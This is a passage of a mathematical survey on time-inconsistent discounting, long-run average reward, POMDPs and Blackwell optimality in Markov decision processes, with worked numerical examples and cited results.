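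An agent that plays an equilibrium can change its choice when an option it would not choose disappears. To predict its choice, one has to know both how it values the available outcomes and what would tempt its later selves.

### When the policy may depend only on the state

Lattimore and Hutter's equilibrium may depend on the whole history. In an MDP with sliding weights, every self in a given state faces the same problem. Such an MDP may still have no deterministic equilibrium that prescribes the same action to all of them, even with only two states.

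Suppose an agent has one unpleasant job to do. It receives reward 1/2 at each step it puts the job off, 0 at the step it does the job, and 1 at every step after that. Its discount weights are quasi-hyperbolic with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.8, so they are 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, and the weights after the first sum to 2.

| When the agent does the job | Value to the current self |
|---|---|
| Now | 2 |
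| At the next step | 2.1 |
| In two steps | 1.98 |
| Never | 1.5 |

A naive agent always plans to do the job at the next step and never does it. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state must either do the job whenever it is undone or never do it. If every later self would do the job, the current self prefers to leave it to the next one, since 2.1 is more than 2. If no later self would do it, the current self prefers to do it now. So neither policy is an equilibrium.

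The problem disappears if the policy can also use the step number, which the history contains. Consider a policy that does the job at odd steps and puts it off at even steps. At an odd step, putting the job off delays it by two steps, which is worth 1.98, while doing it immediately is worth 2. At an even step, the next self will do the job, so waiting is worth 2.1, which is also more than 2. No self gains by deviating. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guarantees that a policy of this kind exists, so the failure of state-based policies does not contradict the theorem.

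Randomising is the other way out. Suppose every self does the job with probability 1/2. Let U be the value of an undone job at the next step by ordinary geometric weights with a factor of 0.8. It satisfies

U = 1/2 · 4 + 1/2 · (1/2 + 0.8 U),

so U is 3.75. Waiting is then worth 1/2 + 0.4 · 3.75 = 2, exactly as much as doing the job now. Every self is indifferent, so tossing a coin is an equilibrium, although it gives no self more than 2.

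Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a randomised equilibrium that depends only on the current state exists for general discount functions with a finite sum. They assume finitely many states and a continuum of actions, with rewards and transition probabilities that vary smoothly enough across actions. Their proof first adds a small bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the action probabilities and weighted by λ. With this bonus, each self has a single best response that varies continuously with the later selves' behaviour, so a fixed-point theorem applies. Letting λ shrink to 0 gives an equilibrium of the original problem. They note that randomising benefits only inconsistent agents, since under geometric discounting some deterministic policy always does as well.

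### Computing an equilibrium

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that discount geometrically at every step, but with a factor that changes over time. An agent might use a factor of 0.95 at the start and 0.75 one step later. At the start, it prefers a reward of 110 to a reward of 100 that comes one step earlier, because 0.95 · 110 = 104.5. One step later, it prefers the 100, because 0.75 · 110 = 82.5.

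Suppose the discount factor converges as the agent ages. With finitely many states and actions, the difference between the values of two state-based policies is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor. Unless the policies are equivalent, this difference is zero at only finitely many factors, so the best policy can change at only finitely many factors. If the limit is not one of them, then from some step T onwards all the selves agree on a policy, which an ordinary algorithm can compute. Working backwards from T gives the choices of the earlier selves.

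The amount of computation grows with T, and in some cases this can't be avoided. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the input. This holds even if the discount factor is constant up to step T and 0 afterwards. The difficulty arises only when T is large. The input can still be short in that case, because a T of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down.

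An ε-equilibrium, in which no self can gain more than ε by deviating, is easier to find than an exact equilibrium. The algorithm finds a time after which the discount factor stays close enough to its limit, treats the factor as constant from then on, and works backwards from that time. The limit must be below 1 by a known margin, but the algorithm works whether or not the best policy changes at the limit.

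Ignoring distant rewards is not enough, because it still leaves infinitely many selves, each depending on the next. In the waiting problem with a two-step window, for example, every self looks only one step ahead, yet what the first self should do depends on an endless chain of predictions.

Cao and Wang analyse policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly computes the values of the current policy and replaces the policy with the best response to those values. With one fixed geometric discount, each round improves the policy until it is optimal. With inconsistent weights, this is not guaranteed. In the job example, the best response to "always do the job" is to put it off, and the best response to "always put it off" is to do it, so the method alternates between the two forever.

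An entropy bonus of size λ softens the responses. For weights that are mixtures of geometric weights, Cao and Wang prove that the method then converges exponentially fast if the largest discount factor in the mixture is small compared with λ. The resulting policy is close to an equilibrium of the original problem only if λ is small, but a smaller λ requires even stronger discounting.

Their counterexample resembles the job that nobody wants to do. In one state the agent receives a penalty of 2 per step and chooses a probability a of escaping to a state with no penalties, which adds a penalty of 4a. The discount weight at delay k is the average of 0.99^k and 0.01^k, which is nearly a quasi-hyperbolic weight with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.99. The bonus λ is 0.01. If the later selves escape at once, staying gives the current self a discounted future penalty of only about 3, less than the penalty of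 4 for escaping, so it stays. If the later selves hardly ever escape, the future penalty for staying is about 51, so the current self escapes. The method settles into a cycle between these two cases. With the bonus, the problem has just one equilibrium, in which the agent escapes with probability of about one half at each step, but the method moves away from it even when it starts nearby.

*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) gives a method for learning an equilibrium without knowing the environment's dynamics, in continuous time and up to a fixed end date. The method keeps estimates of how earlier selves would value the outcomes of the current policy. Given these estimates, it improves the policy by gradient steps on an ordinary, time-consistent problem with adjusted rewards. It then updates the estimates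 to match the new policy, and repeats. It avoids an entropy bonus because that would change the problem the agent solves.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on two portfolio problems with known solutions. In the first, where the inconsistency comes from a penalty on variance, the learned policy was close to the exact equilibrium after 10,000 episodes. In the second, which had non-geometric discounting, the learned policy was again close, but the results varied more between runs than under geometric discounting. They prove that the updates of the estimates converge for a given policy, but this does not imply that the whole procedure converges.

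### Learning with hyperbolic weights

Most learning systems with hyperbolic discounting do not search for an equilibrium. The 2019 agent of Fedus and colleagues combines values for several geometric discount factors in the same proportions at every step. It therefore always discounts future rewards as if it had just started, as a naive agent does.

An agent that keeps to its initial weights has to change the proportions in which it mixes discount factors. After t steps, the component with factor γ should count γ^t times as much as it did at the start. If the agent begins with equal shares of the factors 0.5 and 0.99, the share of 0.5 falls to about 0.1 per cent after ten steps, and the agent becomes much more patient. Moghimi and colleagues update the proportions in this way. Their agent follows a binding plan that is best by the weights of the first step, and does not compute an equilibrium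 among selves that each start afresh.

Bayraktar and colleagues object to methods that compute such plans because an inconsistent agent would not keep to them. This is true of an agent whose later selves have new weights and the power to act on them, as people seem to. A program has no such selves unless its designer restarts the weights at every step, so binding it to a plan takes no extra effort. The designer does have to decide when discounting starts. In a game this is the first move, but an endless task may have no natural starting point, and two copies of an agent launched a day apart would make different choices on the same date.

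Moghimi and colleagues tested the agent on 50 Atari games, with κ = 0.05, ten geometric factors, and three training runs per game. The table compares its scores with those of four other agents.

| Compared with | Games in which the binding agent scored higher | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| The method of Fedus and colleagues | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| The same method, with the step number as an input | 33 of 50 | 8% |
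| One geometric factor of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51% |
| Ten geometric factors, acting on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17% |

The second row is the best test of consistency, because both of its agents receive the step number and differ only in their weights. The advantage there is smaller than in the first row, so part of the gain over the older method comes from having the step number. Like the older method, the two geometric agents did not receive it.

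The runs lasted 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. The scores were undiscounted totals of rewards clipped to a fixed range, which no agent was trained to maximise exactly. The results therefore show that keeping to the initial weights helps an agent learn to play well, but they do not show how close it comes to the best hyperbolic plan.

In a smaller experiment, changing the weights changed the plan. An investor can buy one goal halfway through a 30-period horizon and another at the end. The late goal costs one and a half times as much as the early one and is worth twice as much. With a geometric factor of 0.99, the learned policy bought the early goal in 28 per cent of simulated runs and the late one in 70 per cent. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.05, the figures were 44 and 59 per cent.

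## Replacing the discount by the long-run average reward

Scoring a policy by its mean reward per step over an endless run weights every step equally, so the designer doesn't have to choose discount weights or a time scale. The average can also distinguish policies whose total rewards are both infinite, such as the two repeating schedules in the holiday problem, which average 2/3 and 1/2.

### Lower and upper limits

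Let U_n = (r_1 + … + r_n)/n be the mean of the first n rewards. The average reward is the limit of U_n as n grows, if that limit exists. Hutter gives a reward sequence for which it does not exist: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with the run length doubling each time.

| After the run of | Steps so far | Ones so far | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
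| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

The mean reward in Hutter's sequence keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3. Its lower limit, the limit of the lowest mean from step k onwards as k grows, is 1/3, and its upper limit is 2/3. Both limits always exist when rewards are bounded, so scoring policies by either one gives every policy a value. The choice of limit can change the ranking, since a steady reward of 1/2 beats Hutter's sequence on the lower limit and loses to it on the upper limit. Most authors use the lower limit, which counts only the mean reward that a policy sustains.

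When rewards are random, one can either average the mean reward over the possible histories and then take the lower limit, or take the lower limit in each history and then average. Suppose a fair coin selects either Hutter's sequence or the same sequence with zeros and ones exchanged. The expected mean is 1/2 at every step, so the first method gives 1/2. Both sequences have lower limit 1/3, so the second method gives 1/3. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, use the first method, and Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, use the second. Both methods give the same supremum over policies in the problems they study, which have finitely many states, actions and signals.

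### Finite MDPs

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state has the best average from every starting state. This follows from two older results. The first is Blackwell's theorem of 1962, which Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002) recall in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*: one such policy, π, is optimal for every geometric discount factor close enough to 1. The second is a theorem that Hardy and Littlewood proved in 1914, which Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010) state in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*. For any bounded sequence of rewards, as the factor approaches 1,

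lower limit of the means ≤ lower limit of the normalised discounted sums ≤ upper limit of the normalised discounted sums ≤ upper limit of the means,

and if the two middle quantities are equal, all four are.

Any other policy, including one that uses the whole history, scores at most the average of π. Its score is the lower limit of its expected means, which is at most the lower limit of its discounted values as the discount factor approaches 1. Once the factor is close enough to 1, those values are at most the discounted values of π. Under π the states form a finite Markov chain, so the expected means and discounted values of π converge to the same number.

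### Infinitely many states

In the waiting problem, the agent collects at most one reward, and that reward is less than 1. The mean reward over the first n steps is therefore below 1/n, so every policy has a long-run average reward of 0. This makes every policy optimal, including the one that waits forever.

Now suppose that stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1) at that step and at every later one. The average reward is then t/(t+1) for stopping at step t and 0 for never stopping. The supremum is 1, and no policy reaches it, randomised or not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent stops at step 9 or 10, as in the original problem. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), an agent that starts at age 1 stops at once and receives 1/2 forever, while one that starts at age 100 stops at the tenth step and receives 10/11 forever after.

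Continuity in the policy fails for the long-run average reward, as it does in the waiting problem with equal weights. The average has no effective horizon, so two policies that agree for the first million steps can have averages of 0 and 1.

No finite stretch of rewards affects the long-run average, so an agent that idles for a million steps and then earns 1 at every step has an average of 1, the same as an agent that earns 1 from the start. A finite test therefore cannot establish an agent's average unless the tester knows something about the environment.

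A single action can still matter a great deal, because its consequences may last forever. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a reward of 0 at every step, with no way back. An agent that doesn't know which is which may choose the wrong door at step 1 and get an average reward of 0 instead of 1. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, therefore assume that the best average reward is the same from every state, which rules out such traps.

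Past rewards don't affect the long-run average, so an agent ranks its remaining plans the same way as it ages and has no reason to abandon its plan. It may still procrastinate. Suppose the agent can begin a job at any time, and the job gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Beginning tomorrow yields the same average as beginning today, so an agent that only ensures the best average remains achievable may never begin, as in the waiting problem.

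An optimal policy can exist even with infinitely many states. In the holiday problem, repeating k days of work followed by k² days of holiday forever gives an average reward of k/(k+1), so no fixed cycle reaches 1. An agent that works for one day, then two, then three, and takes the holiday it has earned each time, reaches an average of 1 in the limit. After ten rounds it has worked for 55 days and rested for 385, a mean of 0.875, and after a hundred rounds the mean is 0.985. Unlike in the stopping problem, this agent can keep revising its choice.

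### The average and the discounted value of the far future

Hutter compares the average reward U_n with V_k, the normalised discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards. He proves that if the discount weights never increase and have a finite sum, and if U_n and V_k both converge as n and k grow, then the two limits are equal. This holds for every bounded reward sequence, whatever environment produced it.

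The limit of the average reward and the limit of the normalised discounted value can each exist without the other. For example, with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … and a discount factor of 0.9, the average reward converges to 0.5, but the normalised discounted value has no limit. It alternates between 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.526 just before a reward of 1 and 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.474 just before a reward of 0.

Which limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon by the ratio Γ_k/γ_k, which is the number of steps the remaining discount weight would last if every step used as much as step k.

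| Weights | Γ_k/γ_k | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 10 | If V_k converges, so does U_n |
| Quadratic, 1/(k(k+1)) | k + 1 | If either converges, so does the other |
| Near-harmonic, 1/(k ln² k) | about k ln k | If U_n converges, so does V_k |

In general, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, then V_k converges whenever U_n does, and if it grows at most in proportion to k, then U_n converges whenever V_k does.

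If the rewards alternate between runs of ones and zeros of lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, each run is short compared with the time already past, so the average reward U_n tends to 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the runs soon outgrow the horizon, and V_k swings between values near 0 and values near 1. With quadratic weights, V_k covers more and more runs and tends to 1/2. In Hutter's sequence, where the runs double in length, U_n has no limit, and with quadratic weights V_k also swings between 1/3 and 2/3. Near-harmonic weights reach so far ahead that V_k converges to 1/2 even though U_n does not converge.

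The proof for long horizons writes V_k as a combination of means. With δ_j = γ_j − γ_{j+1}, which is never negative because the weights never increase,

V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_{j ≥ k} δ_j · [ j·U_j − (k−1)·U_{k−1} ].

If the average reward up to each step from k − 1 onwards is within ε of some number α, then V_k is within (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k)·ε of α. For quadratic weights, the multiplier of ε is always below 3. For geometric discounting with factor 0.9, it is 1 + 0.2k, or 201 at step 1,000, so the bound becomes useless as k grows.

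The condition that the weights never increase cannot be dropped. If the rewards are 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, and the weights are positive only at even steps, then V_k is always 0 while the long-run average reward is 1/2.

Hutter's theorem compares the discounted value and the average reward of a single reward sequence. It doesn't imply that an agent that maximises discounted value also maximises average reward, since the two objectives can lead the agent to choose different sequences.

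### Long lifetimes and weak discounting

One can also keep the agent at step 1 and let the discount factor approach 1. By Hardy and Littlewood's theorem, the normalised discounted value of a fixed reward sequence then tends to its long-run average, if it has one. But if the agent chooses a new plan for each discount factor, its value may not approach the best long-run average. In the deferred-pay problem, waiting t steps earns a reward of 1 at each of the next t steps and nothing afterwards. Every fixed plan has a long-run average of 0, but the best normalised discounted value tends to 1/4 as the discount factor approaches 1, and the best average over the first m steps tends to 1/2 as m grows.

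| Objective | Best plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward over a known lifetime of n steps | Wait n/2 steps | 1/2 |
| Normalised discounted value, factor γ near 1 | Wait until γ^t is about 1/2 (69 steps for 0.99) | 1/4 |
| Average over an endless run | All plans tie | 0 |

Suppose an agent chooses how many steps t to wait, then receives a reward of 1 for the next t steps and 0 afterwards. Its average reward over a lifetime of 2t steps is 1/2, and its discounted score is γ^t − γ^{2t}, which is largest when γ^t = 1/2. The best average therefore stays near 1/2 as the lifetime grows, while the best discounted score stays near 1/4 as γ approaches 1. Lehrer and Sorin built the first example in which these limits differ. Oliu Barton and Vigeral describe a version with a vehicle that can accelerate but not brake. It starts at rest at position 0 and avoids a cost only while it is between positions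 1 and 2. Because it never slows down, it spends no more time in that zone than it took to get there, so the largest shares of the cost it can avoid are again 1/2 and 1/4.

Lehrer and Sorin also found the condition that rules this out, in *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (1992). The best mean over n steps converges uniformly, meaning at a common rate for all starting states, if and only if the best normalised discounted value does, and the two limits are then equal. In the deferred-pay problem, the best mean over n steps tends to 1/2 from any given state, but not uniformly. For every n there is a state in which the agent has already waited n steps, and from there it can stop and collect 1 at each of the next n steps, so its best mean over those steps is 1.

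Uniform convergence doesn't guarantee that one plan does well at every long lifetime. In *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*, Renault (2008) distinguishes between agents that know how long their lifetime is and agents that know only that it is long. An agent of the second kind needs, for each ε, a single plan whose mean reward is within ε of the best for every sufficiently long lifetime. Renault cites counterexamples by Monderer and Sorin and by Lehrer and Monderer in which the best means converge uniformly but no such plan exists.

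He proves that such plans exist in MDPs with finitely many states, however many actions there are. For infinitely many states, he treats deterministic problems and requires three things: for any given precision, finitely many states approximate all the others; nearby states have similar rewards; and an agent in one of two nearby states can match any move from the other without increasing the distance between them. An environment that depends on its whole past need not satisfy any of these conditions.

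### Finitely many hidden states

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the environment's state and gets only a signal that depends on it. From the agent's point of view, the next signal can depend on the whole past, because an old signal may still be evidence about the current state. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states, actions and signals, the best mean reward over n steps and the best normalised discounted value converge to the same limit as n grows and the discount factor approaches 1. For every ε > 0, a single policy is within ε of the best for every sufficiently long lifetime and every discount factor close enough to 1. According to *A distance for probability spaces, and long-term values in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Renault later removed the assumption that there are finitely many signals and actions.

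Rosenberg and colleagues show with a small example that one can't replace ε by 0. A machine starts switched off, and the agent can press a switch or collect. Pressing turns the machine on with probability 1/2, and once on, it stays on. The reward is 1 if the agent collects while the machine is on, and 0 otherwise. The agent sees neither the state nor its rewards.

Pressing k times and then collecting forever gives an average reward of 1 − 2^−k, so no number of presses is best. But the agent can reach an average of 1 by pressing at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and collecting at all others. After 1,024 steps it has pressed 11 times, which is about 1 per cent of the steps, and the chance that the machine is still off is 1/2048. Still, no policy is optimal for every discount factor close to 1. Whenever the agent collects and then presses, reversing the two would be better. An agent that never presses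 after collecting either stops pressing at some point or never collects, and neither is optimal.

The policy that reaches 1 has to keep track of the step number, which grows without limit. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that in every finite POMDP, for every ε > 0, some policy with finite memory comes within ε of the best average. With ε = 0.01, an agent in the example only needs to count to seven, since seven presses give 127/128. In general, remembering the last few signals and actions is not enough, because the agent may need to remember a fact from long ago.

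### Why no algorithm can find the best average

Although finite memory is enough, no algorithm can compute in general how good the best policy is. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that, when an agent has only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed time limit, it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They extend the result to POMDPs with discounted and undiscounted total rewards.

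With discounting, searching to the effective horizon still approximates the optimal value, and only comparing that value exactly with a threshold is impossible. With the long-run average reward, even approximating the optimal value is impossible in general, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that this holds for agents that receive no signals.

Their result on finite memory makes it possible to approximate the optimal average reward from below. A policy with finite memory in a finite POMDP produces a finite Markov chain, so a program can list all such policies and calculate the average reward of each. The best average found so far rises towards the optimum. If the optimum is above a given number, the program eventually confirms it, but if the optimum is below that number, the program may search forever. Running the program longer can therefore find better policies, but it never shows how much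 better a policy could be.

Asadi and colleagues study a class of POMDPs in which the best long-run average reward can be approximated. They call a POMDP revealing if, after every transition, including one that leaves the state unchanged, the agent has some positive probability of receiving a signal that identifies the new state exactly. The agent therefore knows the exact state from time to time. Their algorithm first finds the sets of situations in which the agent can stay forever and approximates the best average in each. It then treats settling into one of these sets as a single bet with the same value, which leaves only the problem of reaching a good set.

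The running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and Asadi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even if an error just under 1/2 is allowed. They also list results from 2025 and 2026 for POMDPs in which the agent's beliefs eventually stop depending on its initial belief. In a revealing POMDP the initial belief can matter forever, as with the two doors.

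### Should learning agents maximise the average?

Most learning algorithms for endless tasks use a geometric discount factor, but researchers disagree about whether the factor belongs to the task or to the algorithm. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, made it part of the task and let it vary between transitions, so a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, after which the agent continues from a new start.

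She tested this on a simulated taxi that is penalized for each step and each turn, with the penalty for turns doubled once the passenger is aboard. With a discount factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi ignored the turns it would have to make afterwards when it approached the passenger, and its total reward was −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, its total reward was −7.7. A constant factor should also have led to the better route, but numerical errors led to worse ones.

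*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should give up discounting in tasks that never end. The argument concerns agents that cannot represent every policy, such as a neural network that must treat many states alike. Suppose two states X and Y alternate, and the agent must take the same action in both. Going left gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, while going right gives 0 in X and 0.95 in Y. With a discount factor of 0.9, the normalised values are as follows.

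| Policy | From X | From Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.475 |

Left is better from X and right is better from Y, so neither policy is optimal in the usual sense of having the highest discounted value in every state. The long-run average reward ranks them unambiguously.

Naik and colleagues object to ranking policies by their discounted value from the first state, because an agent may never see that state again and so it makes little sense to judge long-run performance by it. They add that averaging the discounted values over states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one, gives the average reward, whatever the discount factor. For example, the mean of 0.526 and 0.474 is 0.5.

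Ordinary learning algorithms, however, choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state instead of maximising this weighted mean. In an example from Naik and colleagues, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. Both choices return it to the start in five steps, so they average 0.2 and 0.4 per step, but the agent takes the smaller reward unless its discount factor is above 0.84. If the loops took a hundred steps, the factor would have to be above 0.993. A high enough factor exists for every finite MDP, but the designer doesn't know it in advance, and many algorithms become unstable as the factor approaches 1.

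This is a good case against a fixed factor, but Naik and colleagues go too far when they conclude that some representable policy always maximizes the average. If the agent with the switch has no memory and presses with the same probability p at every step, its average is 1 − p for every p above 0, because the machine eventually comes on, and 0 for p = 0. The supremum is 1, and no p attains it. The discounted value from the start does have a maximum, which for a factor of 0.99 is about 0.75, at p ≈ 0.12. So the average ranks all the policies, but as in the stopping problem, a complete ranking need not have a best element.

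More recent work uses discounting as a tool for reaching a good average. Hong and Tewari replace the average-reward problem with a discounted one and rely on the bound

| (1 − γ)·V*(s) − J* | ≤ (1 − γ)·S,

where V*(s) is the optimal discounted value from state s without normalisation, J* is the best average, and S is the span, the largest difference in total reward that the choice of starting state makes under the best policy. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, starting on a 1 is worth 1/2 more than starting on a 0. With a factor of 0.9 the bound is 0.05, and the actual gap is 0.026. If a bad state could cost the agent 100 units of reward, a gap of at most 0.01 would require a factor of 0.9999.

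Their algorithm applies to MDPs in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. Its total shortfall against the best average reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the shortfall per step tends to 0. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. Earlier methods with the same guarantee needed either much more computation or stronger assumptions. However, the designer has to supply the span or an upper bound on it, and so still needs to know roughly how long a mistake can matter.

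For a finite MDP without traps, the average is a sound objective, and discounting is a way to compute with it. In environments that depend on the whole past, summable weights still guarantee that an optimal policy exists, but the average does not. Even in finite MDPs, Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the average "often too asymptotic" as a measure of performance. They look for learning algorithms that meet stricter criteria, which also count the agent's losses along the way.

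## Comparing policies with equal averages: overtaking, bias and Blackwell optimality

Changing finitely many rewards doesn't change the long-run average, so policies with equal averages can still differ in total reward. Suppose one policy earns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, … and another earns 0, 2, 0, 0, …. Both average 0, but from step 2 onwards the second policy's total is ahead by 1. If the first reward counts in full and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the policies are worth 1 and 2γ, so the second has the higher discounted value whenever γ is above 1/2.

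### Overtaking

A policy overtakes another if, from some step on, its expected cumulative reward is at least as high. A policy is overtaking optimal if it overtakes every other policy from every starting state. Like the average, this comparison weights all steps equally, but it also counts early rewards.

However, the lead in total reward can alternate between two policies forever, as it does when one earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and the other earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ….

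| Cumulative reward after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Neither overtakes the other. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) describes a three-state MDP that produces this pair, apart from a constant added to both first rewards. The agent's only choice is at the start, after which it alternates between two states forever, so this MDP has no overtaking-optimal policy. Some MDPs with random transitions also have none.

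One response is to call a policy optimal if no other policy strictly overtakes it. Economists who study optimal growth often use this weaker definition, but it makes both policies in the example optimal. Another response is average overtaking, which Arthur Veinott introduced in the 1960s and which averages the lead over time. The first policy's lead is 1, −1, 1, −1, …, which averages to 0, so the policies tie.

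### Bias and the terms after it

A policy's bias is the total amount by which its rewards exceed their long-run average. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, … have bias 1, and 0, 2, 0, 0, … have bias 2. The rewards 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … average 1, and the running total of the excess alternates between 0 and −1. When the running total doesn't converge, as here, the bias is its long-run mean, which is −1/2 in this example. The rewards 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … also have bias −1/2.

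These two policies therefore tie on average and on bias, but their discounted values differ by

1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The first policy is better for every γ below 1, by 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The difference shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the two policies have the same average and the same bias.

A series expansion shows what the average and the bias leave out. Let ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, the interest rate that corresponds to γ, and give step t the weight γ^t. As Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) recall in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, the discounted value of a policy that always takes the same action in the same state of a finite MDP is

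V = y₋₁/ρ + y₀ + y₁ρ + y₂ρ² + …

for every small enough ρ. The first coefficient is the average and the second is the bias. For a single reward, y₁ is minus the reward times the step at which it arrives, so y₁ penalises delay.

| Rewards | Average y₋₁ | Bias y₀ | y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 0, 2, 0, 0, … | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 1 | −1/2 | 3/4 |
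| 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

When ρ is small, the first coefficient in which two policies differ decides which is better. Veinott used this in 1969 to define a series of increasingly strict criteria. A policy π is d-sensitive optimal if, for every other policy π′ and every starting state,

lim inf_{γ→1} (1 − γ)^(−d) · (V^π − V^π′) ≥ 0.

Equivalently, no other policy has a better list y₋₁, …, y_d, comparing lists by the first entry that differs. Setting d = −1 gives average optimality, and d = 0 gives bias optimality, also called 0-discount optimality or 1-optimality. In the alternating-lead example, both policies are optimal for d = 0 because their difference tends to 0. For d = 1, the formula divides the difference by 1 − γ, and the result tends to 1/2, so only the first policy is optimal.

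### Blackwell's theorem

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

The proof compares the finitely many policies of this kind. If P contains a policy's transition probabilities and r its rewards, its values solve the linear equations V = r + γPV. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such values are either equal for every γ or cross at only finitely many discount factors, a fact that Gan and colleagues also use to compute equilibria. So there is a discount factor below 1 above which no values cross and the ranking of the policies stays the same. For each discount factor, one of these policies is optimal from every state, so a policy that is optimal for one factor above this threshold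 is optimal for all factors above it.

In the first example, the policies have values 1 and 2γ. The policy that earns 2 at step 2 has the higher value for every γ > 1/2, so it is Blackwell optimal.

In a finite MDP, the criteria are related as follows.

- Blackwell optimality implies d-sensitive optimality for every d, and d-sensitive optimality implies the same for every smaller d. If there are n states, d = n − 2 is already enough for Blackwell optimality. The example of the alternating lead has three states, and d = 1 settles it.
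- Overtaking optimality implies bias optimality, which is equivalent to average overtaking. With infinitely many states, this equivalence can fail.
- Neither overtaking nor Blackwell optimality implies the other.

In the example of the alternating lead, the Blackwell-optimal policy does not overtake its rival. A policy can also overtake its rival without being Blackwell optimal. The reward sequences 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, … have the same cumulative total from step 2 onwards, so each overtakes the other, but only the first is Blackwell optimal.

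Overtaking can favour a policy that is worse for every discount factor. In an example adapted from *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019), an agent wants to reach a target, and the only reward is 1 on arrival. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.3 at every step. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.25 at every later one. B arrives after 3 steps on average and A after 3.33, and B has the higher discounted value for every γ below 1. But the probability of not having arrived after n steps is 0.7^n under A and 0.5 · 0.75^(n−1) under B. From step 6 onwards this probability is lower under A, so A overtakes B and is the better choice for any fixed deadline of six or more steps.

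Jonsson's definition of overtaking is slightly looser, since it allows a policy to lag behind if the gap shrinks to 0. Both plans are overtaking optimal under this definition because both arrive eventually.

### The Blackwell threshold

Solving a single discounted problem with a high enough discount factor gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest number such that, for every discount factor above it, every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that this threshold exists and is below 1 in every finite MDP. Blackwell-optimal policies also maximize average reward, so the same calculation solves the average-reward problem.

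The definition covers every discounted-optimal policy because policies can tie. Suppose that one policy earns rewards of 0.81, 0, 1 and another earns 0, 1.8, 0, with no rewards after that. The first policy's value minus the second's is (0.9 − γ)², so the first is optimal for every discount factor. The two tie at γ = 0.9, where an algorithm may return the second policy, which is not Blackwell optimal. The threshold is therefore 0.9.

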